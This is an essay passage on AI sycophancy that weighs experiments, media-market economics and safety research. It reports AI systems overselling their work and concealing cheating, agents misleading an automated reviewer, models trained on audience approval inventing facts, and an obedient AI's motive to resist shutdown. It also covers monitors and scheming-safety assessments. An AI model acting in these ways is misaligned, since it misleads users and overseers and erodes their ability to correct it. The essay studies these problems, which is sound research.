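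Ibrahim and colleagues ran a related experiment with 1,099 people that did include a neutral AI. A single conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with the neutral AI did. This suggests part of the earlier effect came from the condemning AI. But if people take a neutral reply as approval, as Cheng and colleagues observed, a neutral AI may leave them just as sure of themselves as a flattering one, and an AI may have to disagree openly with the founder to change her mind.

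Open disagreement has modest effects. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people changed their stated opinion about 37% of the time, with no significant difference between the four versions of the AI. They ended up less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one, but the overall difference in confidence across the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. In a second study, 198 people revised emails using the AI's feedback, and the candid version produced no measurably better emails than the flattering ones. The emails were simple complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, so they may have left little room for candid feedback to help.

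Over three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues detected a social harm. People with the sycophantic AI reported slightly less satisfaction with their dealings with other people than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. They also became almost as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. This could affect later decisions, because friends are among the people most likely to tell the founder something that her AI won't. But the researchers found no significant effect on people's intellectual humility, and the sycophantic AI left people no more certain of their views than the neutral one did.

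### Which findings apply to the founder?

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from comparing flattery with different alternatives. A flattering adviser can be better than no adviser, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, and still leave people less willing to apologise than a harsh critic would. The studies also measure different outcomes. A person can choose investments more carefully after a conversation without becoming any humbler about a quarrel.

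The tasks differ in how much the AI can add. When a user asks about a lottery or a tax bill, the AI can supply facts and arguments the user has missed, and these can outweigh its flattery. It has less to add about a quarrel because it knows only what one side has told it. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which was probably the main thing the user was missing. Their AI also flattered more strongly, because it was instructed to treat the user as justified, whereas nearly two-fifths of the arguments from Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot opposed the user's leaning.

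The founder's question partly resembles both. An AI can tell her how often similar ventures fail and which costs founders tend to forget, so even a flattering one might teach her something. But the AI relies on her account of her own talents and her customers' enthusiasm, much as it relies on one side's account of a quarrel.

Conlon and Schwardmann's investment task is the closest in subject to the founder's decision. Participants divided money between a savings account and a real investment fund, and received the value of their choice a year later. But the sums were small, and participants had formed their leaning only minutes before. The researchers warn that flattery may have stronger effects where a person's identity or self-image is involved. Their participants had little reason to resist a good argument against their first thought, whereas the founder may have spent months imagining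 her new life.

Cheng and colleagues' live conversations and Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study come closer to that kind of attachment. Their participants discussed matters from their own lives that had no answer to look up. However, the conflicts in the live conversations were in the past and deliberately low-stakes. The three-week study included decisions that people were still considering, some of which might be unwise, such as ending a friendship. But its main results concern how people felt about the AI and about each other, and don't show whether the advice led them to choose badly.

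Researchers could test this more directly by recruiting people who were about to make a costly decision and randomly giving each person an ordinary assistant, a candid one or none. They would then have to record what people did and how it turned out, which could take years for a new business.

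## Does competition between AI companies reward flattery or candour?

A company that sells a flattering AI may please its customers, but a rival can try to win them over with better advice. Economists have long studied the same contest between newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) begin an essay on news markets with the old idea that people reach the truth when they hear more points of view, but caution that this idea is several steps removed from competition between actual media firms. Firms compete for customers, so whether competition makes them more truthful depends on what customers want and can check.

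### Customers who enjoy agreement

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) assumes that readers like news that fits their beliefs but dislike heavy slant. Newspapers slant by choosing which facts to print. Suppose unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper warns of recession, reports how many more people are out of work and quotes a gloomy economist. Another suggests that a recovery is near, mentions a rise of just 0.2 percentage points and quotes a cheerful strategist. Neither newspaper prints anything false, so this kind of slant is the same thing as shading by an AI.

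In the model, a reader's enjoyment falls with the square of the slant and with the square of the distance between the report and her belief. A paper with no competitors earns most by printing:

report = (k × belief + c × facts) / (k + c)

Here k is how strongly the founder wants confirmation, and c is how strongly she dislikes slant. Suppose she expects first-year sales of £100,000, but the facts point to £40,000. If k and c are equal, the most profitable AI forecasts £70,000. If c is three times k, it forecasts £55,000.

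When all readers share a belief, competition between newspapers lowers the price but does not change the slant. Readers would enjoy a straighter report less, so both newspapers print the same slanted report and undercut each other until neither makes a profit. Adding more newspapers does not change this. If readers want only information, no newspaper slants its reports, whether or not it has competitors.

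When readers disagree with one another, competition makes the slant worse. A single newspaper aims at the average reader, provided readers' beliefs aren't too far apart. Two rival newspapers take positions further apart than their readers' beliefs. If beliefs run from −1 to 1, the newspapers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5. They do this because similar newspapers must compete on price, while a reader who hates the other newspaper won't switch for a small discount. This motive would be weaker for chatbots that people use for free.

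Unlike a newspaper, an AI can also write a separate answer for each customer. The same product can give the founder a hopeful answer and her anxious brother a gloomy one. Each customer then resembles an audience that shares one belief, and for such an audience the model predicts that competition will lower the AI's price without making it more candid.

Mullainathan and Shleifer do find one benefit in a divided market. A conscientious reader who reads both newspapers can recover all the facts, because each prints what the other leaves out. But if both slant the same way, the reader learns only what the less slanted one prints. The founder would be in this position if she consulted two AIs that both knew her hopes, since both would tend to leave out the discouraging facts. A second opinion would be more useful to her if she asked for it without revealing those hopes.

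### Customers who want the truth

Companies can also have an incentive to flatter customers who don't want flattery. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) assume that readers want accurate news but don't know which outlets are good at finding it. Such a reader reasonably thinks better of an outlet whose reports match her expectations. Outlets therefore slant their reports towards those expectations to look reliable, which can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets.

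In the founder's trust calculation, a yes raised her trust in the AI and a no lowered it. A company that wants to keep her as a customer therefore has the same incentive to have its AI say yes, even if it knows the venture will fail.

Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant when customers receive independent evidence of the truth. The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much evidence this takes. Suppose there is some chance that she learns how the venture turned out before she decides whether to renew her subscription. If she began at even odds, a correct answer would then raise her trust to 67%, and a wrong one would reduce it to zero. If the company wants her expected trust to be as high as possible, candour pays only when that chance is large enough:

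| Founder's initial confidence | Chance of learning the outcome that makes candour pay | The same, if a no stops the venture |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any | Any |
| 80% | More than 33% | More than 54% |
| 95% | More than 46% | More than 86% |

The last column is higher because a founder who takes the AI's advice not to start a venture never sees that the AI was right. If it had flattered her into starting, she could still find out that it was wrong. These figures are for a founder who doesn't suspect the company of flattering her. If she did, she would give it less credit for a yes, and the company would gain less from flattery.

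The founder may renew her subscription several times before she learns how her venture turned out. The reputational model therefore predicts that companies will compete on accuracy where customers check the answers, and that flattery will survive where they don't. This agrees with the limit Byrnes put on his argument.

The two media models imply different remedies. Better evidence about past answers would help a customer who wants the truth, because she would stop mistaking agreement for accuracy, but it would do much less for a customer who enjoys agreement and is already partly aware that she is paying for it.

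Gentzkow and Shapiro also predict that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce slant. A plausible reason is that an accurate report by one outlet lets readers see that another got the story wrong. This works less well for AI because conversations are private. Competitors can't correct the four warm paragraphs the founder received because they never see them. Researchers partly make up for this by publishing comparisons of sycophancy across models, but she can't tell from a model's good average score whether her own answer was slanted.

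### Choosing between two AIs

Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, give a more hopeful account of competition. They model a person who compares answers from two AIs, as raters do in training and some customers do before choosing a product. One AI knows the answer and the other is guessing. Each AI gains only if she chooses it, and she wants to choose the one that knows.

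Suppose a user asks two AIs how much a firm's sales will change next year, and every change from −100% to +100% is equally likely. Her own estimate may be wrong by up to 50 percentage points, so if she estimates growth of 20%, she finds any answer between −30% and 70% plausible. If only one AI gives a plausible answer, she knows that it is the informed one. If both do, she can't tell which is informed, and the result depends on how she breaks the tie.

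If she chooses between plausible answers by tossing a coin, the AI that is guessing does best by forecasting almost no change, because an answer in the middle of the range is the most likely to seem plausible to her. Hörner and Onuchic regard this as a form of sycophancy, since the AI offers what she is already disposed to accept. If she instead favours the plausible answer further from the middle, and does so by the right amount, the guessing AI gains nothing by forecasting little change, and the informed AI does best by telling the truth. Under one rule that achieves this, she picks the more extreme answer about half the time when it is close to zero, rising to 83% of the time when it is at the end of the range.

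The rule costs her nothing, because she applies it only when both answers seem equally credible. How well she does depends on what she already knows:

| Largest possible error in her own estimate | Chance that she chooses the informed AI | Chance that she becomes certain of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 67% | 33% |
| 50 points | 79% | 58% |
| 25 points | 89% | 77% |

In this model, no other procedure, including a longer debate between the AIs, would improve her chance of choosing correctly. This doesn't show that debate is unhelpful in general, because the AIs in the model can only state answers, without reasons or evidence that she could check.

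The result shows that rewarding an AI for winning people's approval need not make it flatter them. But the result depends on people having an unusual habit of leaning towards the less expected answer when two seem equally good. Chatbot Arena users who made mistaken claims about morals or relationships tended to vote for the more agreeable answer, which is nearly the opposite. A company could train its paid raters to break ties in favour of the less expected answer, but not its customers.

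Hörner and Onuchic's argument for truthfulness can allow both AIs to be imperfectly informed, as long as the weaker one has only a blurred version of the stronger one's information. The argument no longer applies if each AI has independent information, which is probably closer to the truth about competing companies. Hörner and Onuchic also leave open whether adding more competitors would help the user.

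Hörner and Onuchic's analysis of reputation suggests that when a well-known AI and a newcomer are both guessing, the well-known one is more likely to tell people what they already expect. Suppose the user thinks the well-known AI is 75% likely to be the informed one, and her own estimate may again be wrong by up to 50 points. In the equilibrium they describe, the well-known AI keeps its forecasts between −33% and 33% when it is guessing, while a guessing newcomer uses the whole range.

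### Training AI to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models directly on competitive success. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

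For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played these people from short character sketches, one of which was of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In one form of training, the model learned to imitate the version the majority preferred. In a second, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the models' writing about products, candidates and articles not used in training for deceptive claims and other problems.

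These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Figures not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Figures not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
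| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Figures not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Figures not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, a trained model said 80 people had died, though the article had reported at least 78. El and Zou also found that populist language in the speeches and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts became more common in both models.

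Invented figures in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, but more than 95% of the posts still contained none. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different forms of training. Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular, so success with an audience doesn't always require deception.

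The instruction to stay faithful did not prevent the increases. It may have limited them, but testing that would require running the experiment without the instruction. The models received no reward for following the instruction, only for being chosen.

The results also depend on who is in the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. On average, misrepresentation of products still rose by 18% and populist language by 19%. But invented figures in campaign speeches did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

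El and Zou tested one of the gains on real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one written after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's in 56.2% of 925 choices, so the simulated customers had predicted what real ones would find appealing. Most of the descriptions contained no misrepresentation, so the test doesn't show that people liked them because they were deceptive.

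No customer in the experiment, simulated or real, received the product. A buyer who unwrapped a plastic watch case would know the pitch was wrong and might return the case or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalise fabrication in this way. Because their experiment leaves out this feedback, which Gentzkow and Shapiro expect to discipline sellers, its results apply better to advice that nobody checks than to products like watch cases, which buyers can inspect.

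The models also wrote on behalf of sellers, candidates and influencers rather than advising their readers. An AI advising the founder would have different instructions, but if her approval decided which version of the AI was kept, it would face the same kind of selection.

### The dispute over GPT-4o

OpenAI learned how attached customers can become to an agreeable AI in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It had withdrawn a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that April. The company presented GPT-5 as much less sycophantic, and acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can sometimes lower users' satisfaction.

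Many users protested. Some had come to think of GPT-4o as a companion, some relied on it for creative work, and some resented losing a familiar tool overnight. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It also made GPT-5 warmer, and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day, but this figure understates demand because people on the free version could not choose it.

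The episode supports Byrnes up to a point, because customers' protests brought back a model with a reputation for flattery. But many of those customers asked for warmth, which an adviser can offer while disagreeing, so their complaints don't show that they wanted flattery itself. The second removal shows that a large company can withdraw a product that some of its customers love, at least when most of the others have stopped using it.

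### Company rules, advertising and politics

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules against sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, tells the assistant not to flatter users or simply agree with them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks for honesty even when it is unwelcome and rules out white lies. It also warns against encouraging people to rely on Claude in ways that don't serve their interests.

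Users and journalists can hold the companies to these rules, but each company interprets and enforces its own. Enforcement can also depend on the subject. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the safety checks rejected the election task but allowed training to win customers and social media engagement.

Advertising could strengthen the incentive to please users. A company that sells advertising space earns more when people spend more time with its product, whether or not they act on good advice. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and said they would not influence the answers. Anthropic announced the same month that Claude would remain free of advertising. Even if advertisers have no influence over individual answers, a company that sells advertising still has a reason to train a model that people enjoy talking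 to for longer. Subscriptions create a milder version of the same problem, because a customer who feels discouraged may cancel.

Some companies also compete on political outlook. xAI promotes Grok as a truth-seeking alternative to chatbots it considers politically biased, and people who ask Grok to check posts on X are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. This looks like the divided market in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. However, in the survey research from Free Systems, Americans of all parties preferred answers they considered unslanted, so a company that appeals to one side may be giving up customers on the other.

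Governments also buy AI models. In July 2025, an American executive order directed federal agencies to buy language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid partisan slant, but the government has to judge what counts as neutral, and officials may see bias more readily in answers they dislike.

### Business customers and legal liability

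Business customers that bear the cost of an AI's mistakes will probably push AI companies towards accuracy. A bank that uses an AI to assess loans loses money if the AI agrees with an overconfident analyst. The bank can test competing models on old loans whose outcomes it knows. Because it buys for thousands of employees at once, one test can decide which company gets a large contract. The founder has neither the old cases nor the bargaining power, but she may still benefit if the AI company sells her the same model.

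But some businesses buy AI to talk to their own customers. A lender whose chatbot advises borrowers may care more about how many loans they take out than about how well they choose. The lender then has the same interests as the sellers in El and Zou's experiment, and a more capable AI could make the advice more persuasive without making it more honest.

A company can also be liable for what its chatbot tells people. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. He could prove the mistake because the airline's website stated the policy. The founder would find it much harder to show that an encouraging forecast was wrong when she received it, or that it caused her loss.

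Existing law deals mainly with deception. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in American commerce, so a company whose AI makes up what a product is made of could be breaking it. The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative or deceptive techniques since February 2025. The ban applies only where they distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it would rarely cover everyday flattery.

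In December 2025 a group of American state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, warning that sycophantic and delusional outputs could violate state law and asking them to adopt safeguards. The letter followed reports that chatbots had encouraged users' delusions or self-harm. Such legal pressure gives companies a strong reason to prevent the most dangerous kinds of agreement, but much less reason to change an answer like the one the founder received, where every sentence is true and the harm is a bad investment she chose to make.

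## Does the argument hold when the person advised runs an AI company or a government?

Herd's main answer to Byrnes is that customers like the founder are not the people whose decisions matter most. He took Byrnes to be imagining mass deployment, in which anybody can use the most capable AI. Herd thinks that would be fatal if the AI could improve itself, so he assumes its developer will let the public use only some of its abilities. People might still ignore good advice from these limited versions, but a few fairly sensible principals would instruct the full system. He also expects the AI's wisdom to grow with its capabilities, because it would keep learning after its release.

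Suppose the head of an AI company has told investors that a much more capable system will launch this year. She asks her company's best AI whether the current safety method will work on the new system.

### Which routes remain?

The market puts less pressure on an AI to please the person it advises when that person runs the company that makes it. She isn't shopping for an adviser, and her company gains nothing by keeping her subscribed. A government is less protected from this pressure, since a minister who dislikes one supplier's AI can consult another's. Competition also gives the head of the company a reason to hope the AI won't recommend a delay, because a delay could let a rival get ahead.

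Training can still lead an AI to give dishonest advice when the person it advises runs an AI company. Her AI probably shares much of its training with the products her company sells, and her good sense doesn't change what that training rewarded. Unlike the founder, she can order different training, but her staff would face the same limits of training an AI on its behaviour.

A leader may rationalise more because she has spent money, hired people and made public promises on the assumption that the method works. If she rose to her position by ignoring cautious advisers and being right, she also has a respectable reason to ignore another one. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd notes a similar bias among the people who decide what to build, who have an extra motive to believe in obedient AI because it lets them stay in control.

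On the other hand, such a leader has experts who can examine the AI's reasons and a board that can require her to explain her decisions. The experiments on AI advice mostly recruited students and members of the public, so we can only guess how strong these effects are in leaders like her.

### Why subordinates agree with the boss

Powerful people had trouble getting candid advice long before AI. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to a supervisor's opinion when their firm judges their performance subjectively, even if the supervisor doesn't enjoy flattery.

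*Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post on the model, explains the mechanism. A boss wants to know some quantity and has a rough estimate of her own. An employee can get a better estimate by working hard, so the boss wants to reward hard work. If nobody will ever learn the true answer, she can only judge the employee's report by how close it is to her own estimate. Rewarding him this way encourages him to work hard if he doesn't know her estimate, but if he can find it out, he earns more by repeating it.

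A simple version shows how far this can distort a report. Suppose the head of the company thinks her safety team needs 3 more months, and an adviser's analysis says 12. Her estimates are typically off by 4 months and his by 2. If she simply combined the two estimates according to their reliability, she would plan for about 10 months. But the adviser's reward depends on how close his report is to her estimate. He also has a hunch, correct in this case, that she thinks 3 months. If all the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, his best report depends on how reliable such hunches are:

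| Typical error in the adviser's hunch about her opinion | Report that earns him most |
|---|---|
| He has no hunch | 12 months |
| 4 months | 7 months |
| 2 months | 4.5 months |
| None | 3 months |

The adviser also conforms more when the principal's judgement is poor, because he can then infer less about her views from his own analysis. If her estimates were typically off by only 1 month, he would report 7 months in the third row instead of 4.5. This supports Herd's hope that sensible principals will get better advice, but it fits Byrnes's suspicion that people who lack wisdom won't get it from an adviser.

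Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty, so firms don't have to choose between them.

### How far does this apply to an AI?

The model fits training better than it fits a conversation. A rater who grades an answer to an unsettled question is in the boss's position, because she has little to compare it with except her own opinion. Developers also need a way to reward good work, as the firm does. But the head of the company probably didn't grade the answers herself. Her AI would have learned to anticipate what raters thought, and it might then try to anticipate what she thinks.

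The AI would have plenty of evidence about the leader's opinions. Her speeches and interviews may be in its training data, and it may have access to her memos. Herd hopes the AI will keep learning, but that could make its advice less honest. Its advice should improve if it learns from events, but learning from her reactions will make it better at predicting her opinion, which moves its reports down the table.

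An AI makes one remedy easier. According to Overcoming Bias, a boss in the model should hide her opinion until the last possible moment. That is hard with colleagues who see her every day, but she can ask a copy of the AI that has no memory of her a neutral question. She can also tell one copy that she favours the launch and another that she opposes it, then compare their answers.

The post's objection to the model, however, is that bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions known. They may want to show dominance, or their own superiors may judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Even a chief executive has to impress investors, customers and suppliers. The head of the company might therefore want a favourable report more to show her board than to guide her own decisions. A minister might want one to show a prime minister, and neither would have any reason to hide her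 opinion from the AI.

The company could also copy Prendergast's remedy by using rewards to train the AI only on questions with known answers. It might lose less by this than a firm does, since an AI doesn't need a bonus to work hard on each report. But the AI might then be worse at questions without known answers. Ewerhart and Schmitz's result suggests there may be a way to avoid this trade-off, though a contract that works for an employee may not work as a training reward.

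Preference training ranks answers against each other, which could make an AI's advice less honest. Cummins and Nyman (2013) found that employees who compete for rank can become yes-men, making investment decisions that agree too much with preconceived ideas. The problem is smaller when the employees' sources of uncertainty are more strongly correlated. Two answers from the same AI share most of their uncertainty, so ranking them may do less harm than ranking independent employees.

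### Will this alignment approach scale to superintelligence?

This is one of Byrnes's examples of a hard-to-check question, and it is what the head of the company needs to know. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported in an April 2026 post that AIs oversell their work, and his examples suggest how an AI's answer could mislead her. He asked an AI to show him data it had prepared, in which the questions gave away part of the answer. The AI displayed a neat sample and mentioned no problem, but when he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately named the flaw. Another AI merged several attempts at a task without clearly saying that one got its good results by blatantly cheating.

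Greenblatt also had separate AIs review the work. This helped, but the reviewers were misled by some write-ups into believing that a task had succeeded when it hadn't. He tailored countermeasures to two specific problems, solving about 80% of one and 50% of the other, and these relied on his own judgement about what to look for. A principal who asks an AI what is wrong with its safety report may therefore learn much more than one who asks for a summary. This favours Herd if she wants to know, but an AI that answers such questions candidly is little help to somebody who avoids asking them.

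Greenblatt's evidence is his own experience and what others told him. He used the models on unusually difficult tasks, often with little supervision, and says he can't always distinguish misalignment from lack of ability. He doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging his work. He gave a 70% chance that the problems on tasks like his would be much smaller within a year. But he thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is hardly easier than producing it. Writing a plan for aligning a superintelligence is such a task.

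In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain how an AI that isn't scheming could still produce a dangerously reassuring safety assessment. Researchers can't release a powerful AI to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they test something else, such as whether it is honest in an experiment. Somebody must then judge what the results imply about the risk of catastrophe. If training rewards research that convinces human reviewers, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but here the company might release the AI before anybody notices them.

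Even sound studies can add up to a false conclusion. Suppose the head of the company thinks there is a 50% chance that her new system is scheming, and reads ten studies of it. Each study is certain to be favourable if the system is safe, and has a 50% chance of being favourable if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one assumption about how AIs behave, which has a 20% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, all ten studies will be favourable whether or not the system is scheming. Ten favourable results then reduce the chance of scheming only to about 17%. Bowkis and colleagues expect such hidden links between studies to be more common when AIs do the research, because the AIs share training data and methods. Their paper is an argument about future research programmes, and doesn't measure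 how often this would happen.

### What AIs achieve when success is measurable

AIs have done much better at alignment research when someone else has defined success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten known problems, including sycophancy and deception. Five agents at a time read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models. A separate program scored each trained model, and the agents never saw the test questions.

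The best methods reduced all ten problems, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents hadn't been optimising for. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. These ideas covered seven of the problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

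The gains on sycophancy were partial. In the runs that tested which parts of the set-up mattered, the full version closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Sycophancy here meant giving way to a user's mistaken belief, so the researchers knew the right answers.

A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed some cases. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an AI more intent on reward could be harder to catch.

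In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This test is closer to what the head of the company wants to do, but Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were nearly equal in ability, and the audit covered only ten problems chosen by the researchers.

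These successes don't contradict Greenblatt's complaints, because the agents had to pass a test they couldn't influence by persuasion. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that researchers can already measure, and say the results may not extend to open-ended work. The head of the company could use the same method to make her AI less sycophantic on known tests. But she would still have to judge whether good scores today mean that a superintelligence will be safe, and she would have a respectable reason, in those scores, to believe what she already hopes.

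### Wise people or good AI?

Byrnes thinks the world will need drastic action, and he sees two ways it could happen. Very wise people could develop obedient AI and act on its unwelcome advice. Or developers could build AIs that care deeply about people and the future, and these AIs would act without asking anyone's permission. He leans towards the second, though he is very uncertain, because he is more sceptical than Herd that the right people will be in charge of an obedient AI, and less sceptical that developers could build an AI with good values.

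Herd agrees that some decisive action will be necessary. He hopes that major governments will ban further development of sapient AGI and use their own AIs to enforce the ban, though he calls this prospect creepy. He would much prefer an AI that acted well on its own values, but he doubts anyone would launch one without first working for a while with a system they controlled.

Building an AI that acts without permission doesn't remove the need for honest advice, because somebody must first decide that its values are good enough. This is also hard to check, and an eager developer could explain away the warnings about it. The advantage is that the world would then no longer depend on people accepting unwelcome advice every time. But if the developer has misjudged the AI's values, nobody may be able to correct the mistake.

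### The case for keeping humans in charge

The main reason to prefer obedience is that a principal who can stop an AI or change its instructions doesn't have to get everything right on the first attempt. In a 2025 post, Herd says he would probably vote for instruction-following over value alignment in the first AGI, while protesting that nobody should be building one yet.

Herd's post also describes problems with this plan. An AI that cares most about its latest instruction has a reason to resist being stopped, because stopping would keep it from finishing the task. Herd suggests telling it to put shutdown first, later instructions second and the current task third, but admits this feels like a clumsy hack. Developers must also decide who counts as a principal and keep impostors from giving orders. If the AI can reason about conflicts between obedience and its other trained aims, and remember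 its conclusions, its behaviour may change in ways developers can't predict.

Herd's remaining problem is closest to Byrnes's. Obedience makes safety depend on humans, whom Herd calls "notoriously unreliable systems" and who may give foolish or malicious instructions. He thinks the danger grows as more people control powerful AIs, because the advantage may go to whoever attacks first. He therefore sees early government control as the realistic way to limit how many people control them, perhaps with an agreement between the United States and China. But with fewer people in control, more depends on whether each of them is willing to hear bad news.

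Herd hopes to use obedient AI only temporarily, so it needs to be just good enough to help researchers work out how to give a later AI good values. The principals would then have to ask it whether the solution was ready, and be willing to wait if it said no.

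## Can an AI shade its answers and still believe it is telling the truth?

Byrnes suspects that a flattering AI will probably believe it is telling the truth, if it has beliefs at all. Suppose the founder's AI does have beliefs. It lies if it thinks her venture will fail and tells her it will succeed. But it could mislead her without contradicting anything it believes. It might mention true points in favour of her plan and leave out the points against it. Its training might have left it too optimistic about new businesses in general. Her confidence might have changed its mind. Or it might have started from the answer she hoped for and found reasons that convinced it.

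Researchers disagree about whether to call this deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false, which leaves out an AI that believes its own bad advice. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, count any output that systematically gives people false beliefs, whatever the model believes. The founder may lose her savings whether or not the AI believes its advice, but a remedy for lying may do nothing if it does.

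### True points, chosen one-sidedly

Suppose there are five true and independent points about the founder's plan. Three favour it, each doubling the odds that the venture will succeed, and two count against it, each halving those odds. If she starts at even odds and hears all five, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ × ½, or 2 to 1, so she should be 67% confident. If she hears only the three favourable points and assumes there are no others, the odds become 8 to 1 and her confidence rises to 89%.

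Whether the AI is sincere depends on whether it selected the favourable points while thinking or while writing its answer. If it had all five points in mind, it was 67% confident but left her 89% confident. If only the favourable points came to mind, it was 89% confident too and told her what it believed. Her message could easily have brought only those points to mind, because someone who loves a plan fills the description with reminders of its strengths.

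Checking the AI's facts would not protect a user, because a chatbot can mislead her with true ones. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between a chatbot and a user who revises her beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, the chatbot sees two facts, and then it reports one of them. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. When the user voices the false view, a sycophantic chatbot looks for a true fact that supports it. It will find one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), whereas a chatbot that picks a fact at random would report one 40% of the time. With ten facts to choose from, the sycophantic chatbot would find one more than 99% of the time, so an AI that knows more can please her more often without lying.

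The researchers ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false view. Even when only a tenth of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Warning users about sycophancy, and letting them estimate how sycophantic the chatbot was, reduced the rate but did not remove the effect. Warned users were misled more often by a chatbot that stated only truths than by one that could make things up, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than fabrication. The settings were arbitrary and some of the increases were small, so the simulations can't be used to estimate how many real people would be misled. But they do show that neither accurate facts nor perfect reasoning fully protects users from being misled.

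### Examples that fit the user's idea

An AI can also select examples, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains why this can be so persuasive. Suppose the founder doesn't know whether customers will choose her product for its quality or for its price, and thinks each is 50% likely. She tells the AI one of these ideas and asks what customers typically say. If they choose it for quality, 80% of comments praise quality, and if they choose it for price, 20% do. An impartial AI would draw its comments from real customers, and with enough of them she would learn the truth. A sycophantic AI gives her comments that would be typical if her idea were right.

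If 100 founders do this, about 50 will name quality. Of these, 40 will see a comment about quality and become 80% sure that quality matters, while 10 will see a comment about price and drop to 20%. The average confidence in quality among these 50 rises to 68%. For the 50 who name price, it falls to 32%. The average over all 100 founders is still 50%, whatever customers want.

Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses, provided that people name each one as often as their beliefs say it is true. The examples then turn up exactly as often as people already expected, which gives:

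average of p(h | old evidence, new example) = p(h | old evidence)

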